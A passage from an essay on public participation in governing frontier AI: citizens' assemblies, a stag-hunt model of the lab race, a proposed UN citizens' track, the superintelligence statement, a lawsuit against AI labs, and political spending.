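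In France, President Macron promised to pass on 150 citizens' proposals on climate policy "without filter", then immediately rejected three of them, and parliament weakened many others. Tang (2026) argues that organisers should therefore commit beforehand to exactly how public input will count. Tang also wants governments to rule out some measures in advance, such as censoring the internet, even if the public demands them. An assembly of 447 people has no more right than five founders to do whatever it likes, so these limits would protect people outside the assembly as well as those in it.

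### Assemblies on the pace of AI

Landemore, Sorota and Tang (2023) had already suggested choosing citizens by lot to help govern AI in *Why picking citizens at random could be the best way to govern*. By August 2026, Landemore thought there might be too little time for a full set of assemblies around the world. She proposed starting with something faster and replacing it in stages:

- within months, chatbots would ask hundreds of millions of users what AI should do, what it should never do and who should govern it, and AI models would draft a global "constitution" from the answers
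- people around the world would then discuss and correct the draft with one another online, with AI facilitators
- local and national assemblies, ideally combined with referendums, would send their conclusions to a global assembly that could approve, change or replace the earlier text

This is a reasonable answer to the complaint that assemblies are too slow. Konya and colleagues' two-week process would fit within the 14 days that Anthropic now waits before using a new frontier model to help build the next. But the faster process is less independent, because the labs would be collecting and summarising opinions about how to restrain them. Landemore acknowledges this, as well as evidence that models' values are often more extreme than people's. She suggests using several models from different companies and recording their disagreements.

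She also points out that men wrote the early democratic constitutions without women, and that later generations corrected the exclusion. But American women waited more than 130 years for a constitutional right to vote. If the reason for hurrying is that AI may become uncontrollable within a few years, a correction that slow could come too late. Weinberg (2026) argues more generally that democratic institutions do not yet have the capacity to govern deliberation that relies on AI.

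In September Landemore (2026), in *Let The People Set The Pace Of Frontier AI*, written with Tang, turned to the race between labs and between countries. They compare it to a stag hunt, a game in which hunters can catch a stag only if everyone cooperates, while any of them can leave to catch a hare alone. The stag is a slowdown long enough to make AI safe, and the hare is a temporary lead. If the stag is worth S to each hunter, a hare is worth H, and q is the chance that all the others stay, it pays to stay when

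q × S > H, or q > H ÷ S

If the stag is worth twice as much as the hare, a hunter needs to be more than 50% confident that all the others will stay. With five rivals who are each 90% likely to stay, independently of one another, the chance that all five stay is 0.9⁵, or 59%. At 85% each, it falls to 44% and the hunt collapses, although everyone would have preferred the stag. A small gain in trust can therefore determine whether the hunt goes ahead.

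Landemore and Tang argue that to gain that trust, labs and governments need inspections and a witness whom all sides believe. Inspectors who work by arrangement with a lab and use its definition of danger won't reassure a rival lab, still less a rival government. Landemore and Tang propose a citizens' assembly that represents humanity's diversity and is independent of both labs and governments. Its members would need experts to inspect the models, but they could judge the findings without having a stake in who wins.

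The argument depends on the race being a stag hunt, in which each side prefers to cooperate as long as the others do. A lab that thinks alignment will be easy, or a country that expects to win, may prefer to race even if everyone else cooperates, and building trust would not change that. Rival states would also have to let the assembly form. In a group of 100 people drawn in proportion to world population, about 17 would be Chinese and four American. China would have to let its members speak freely, and the United States would have to accept advice from a body that was 96% foreign. The assembly could embarrass a government that ignored its advice but could not force that government to slow down.

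Some of the organisation for a global assembly already exists. *Could a Global Citizens’ Assembly Rebalance the Nationalist AI Arms Race?* (Patel and Wilson, 2025) describes a permanent assembly that was being set up to deal with climate change first.

### A citizens' track at the United Nations

Other campaigners want to attach public deliberation to talks that governments are already holding. In August 2025 the UN General Assembly created a scientific panel on AI and a regular Global Dialogue on AI Governance (Stokel-Walker, 2026, *Can the United Nations Help Slow the AI Race?*). More than 2,000 people took part in the first Dialogue, in Geneva on 6–7 July 2026, according to *Advancing AI Governance through Practical, Contextualized Policy Ideas* (Hickok, Kakkar and Pielemeier, 2026).

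On the opening day of the UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance, researchers and campaigners published *A Citizens Track on AI Governance* (Davies, Field Reid and colleagues, 2026), a plan for community assemblies to discuss AI locally. Their conclusions, along with those of a transnational assembly, would feed into the Dialogue. The plan's main argument is that AI policy made without the people it affects will lack legitimacy and may provoke a backlash. Connected by Data, the organisation running the campaign, told the UN in its *Consultation Response on UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance* (2026) that people in different countries tend to express many of the same hopes and fears after an informed discussion. If that is true, assemblies could help governments find rules they can share.

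The track is still a proposal. In September the campaign, Citizens' Track on AI, was holding workshops in San Francisco and Washington to design a toolkit for community assemblies. Even if the UN adopts it, the track will feed into a weak process. MAP-AI, a group that promotes wider participation in AI governance, notes that the Dialogue leads only to voluntary commitments by governments. Global Network Initiative's *Report Launch* describes a meeting where people also complained that nobody could tell how outsiders' contributions affected the outcome.

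### A statement, a lawsuit and elections

In October 2025 the Future of Life Institute published a statement calling for a ban on developing superintelligence until there is "strong public buy-in" and broad scientific agreement that it can be done safely. Hinton, Bengio, Steve Bannon and Prince Harry signed it, and more than 100,000 people later added their names. Unlike the trials, the statement deals directly with superintelligence and would give the public a veto. But it has no legal force and does not define buy-in. Polls would be a poor measure of buy-in, since in 2026 support for a pause depended so much on how the poll questions were worded. A referendum, or an assembly with an agreed mandate, would be a much clearer test.

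Courts can bind companies without their consent. On 12 November 2026, Public Citizen and other nonprofits sued OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and SpaceX's AI division in San Francisco to block further development of the most advanced models. The Claims Journal article *OpenAI, Google, Anthropic Hit With Lawsuit Seeking Halt to Frontier AI Development* (2026) reports that the nonprofits rely on California's laws against unfair business practices and cite company leaders' own warnings that the technology could threaten humanity. Some critics had dismissed such warnings as marketing, but the suit uses them as evidence. Private plaintiffs usually have to show under these laws that they lost money or property, so the judge may have to settle that question before considering the risk of extinction. Musk's case was likewise decided on a deadline. If the nonprofits won, a judge would restrain the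 labs on the public's behalf without the public having chosen the terms.

Elections are the only one of these routes that is open to every adult citizen and selects people who can make binding laws. But they are an imprecise way to express a view on AI, because voters choose candidates for many reasons and, as Jain found, few American voters make AI a priority. People in most countries cannot vote for the governments that could regulate the leading labs.

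Brockman helped to fund Leading the Future, a political group launched in 2025 with more than $100 million to oppose candidates who want stricter state laws on AI. In February 2026 Anthropic gave $20 million to a group that supports regulation. Voters have therefore heard the companies' dispute partly through campaign advertising, paid for by the kind of persuaders Downs described.
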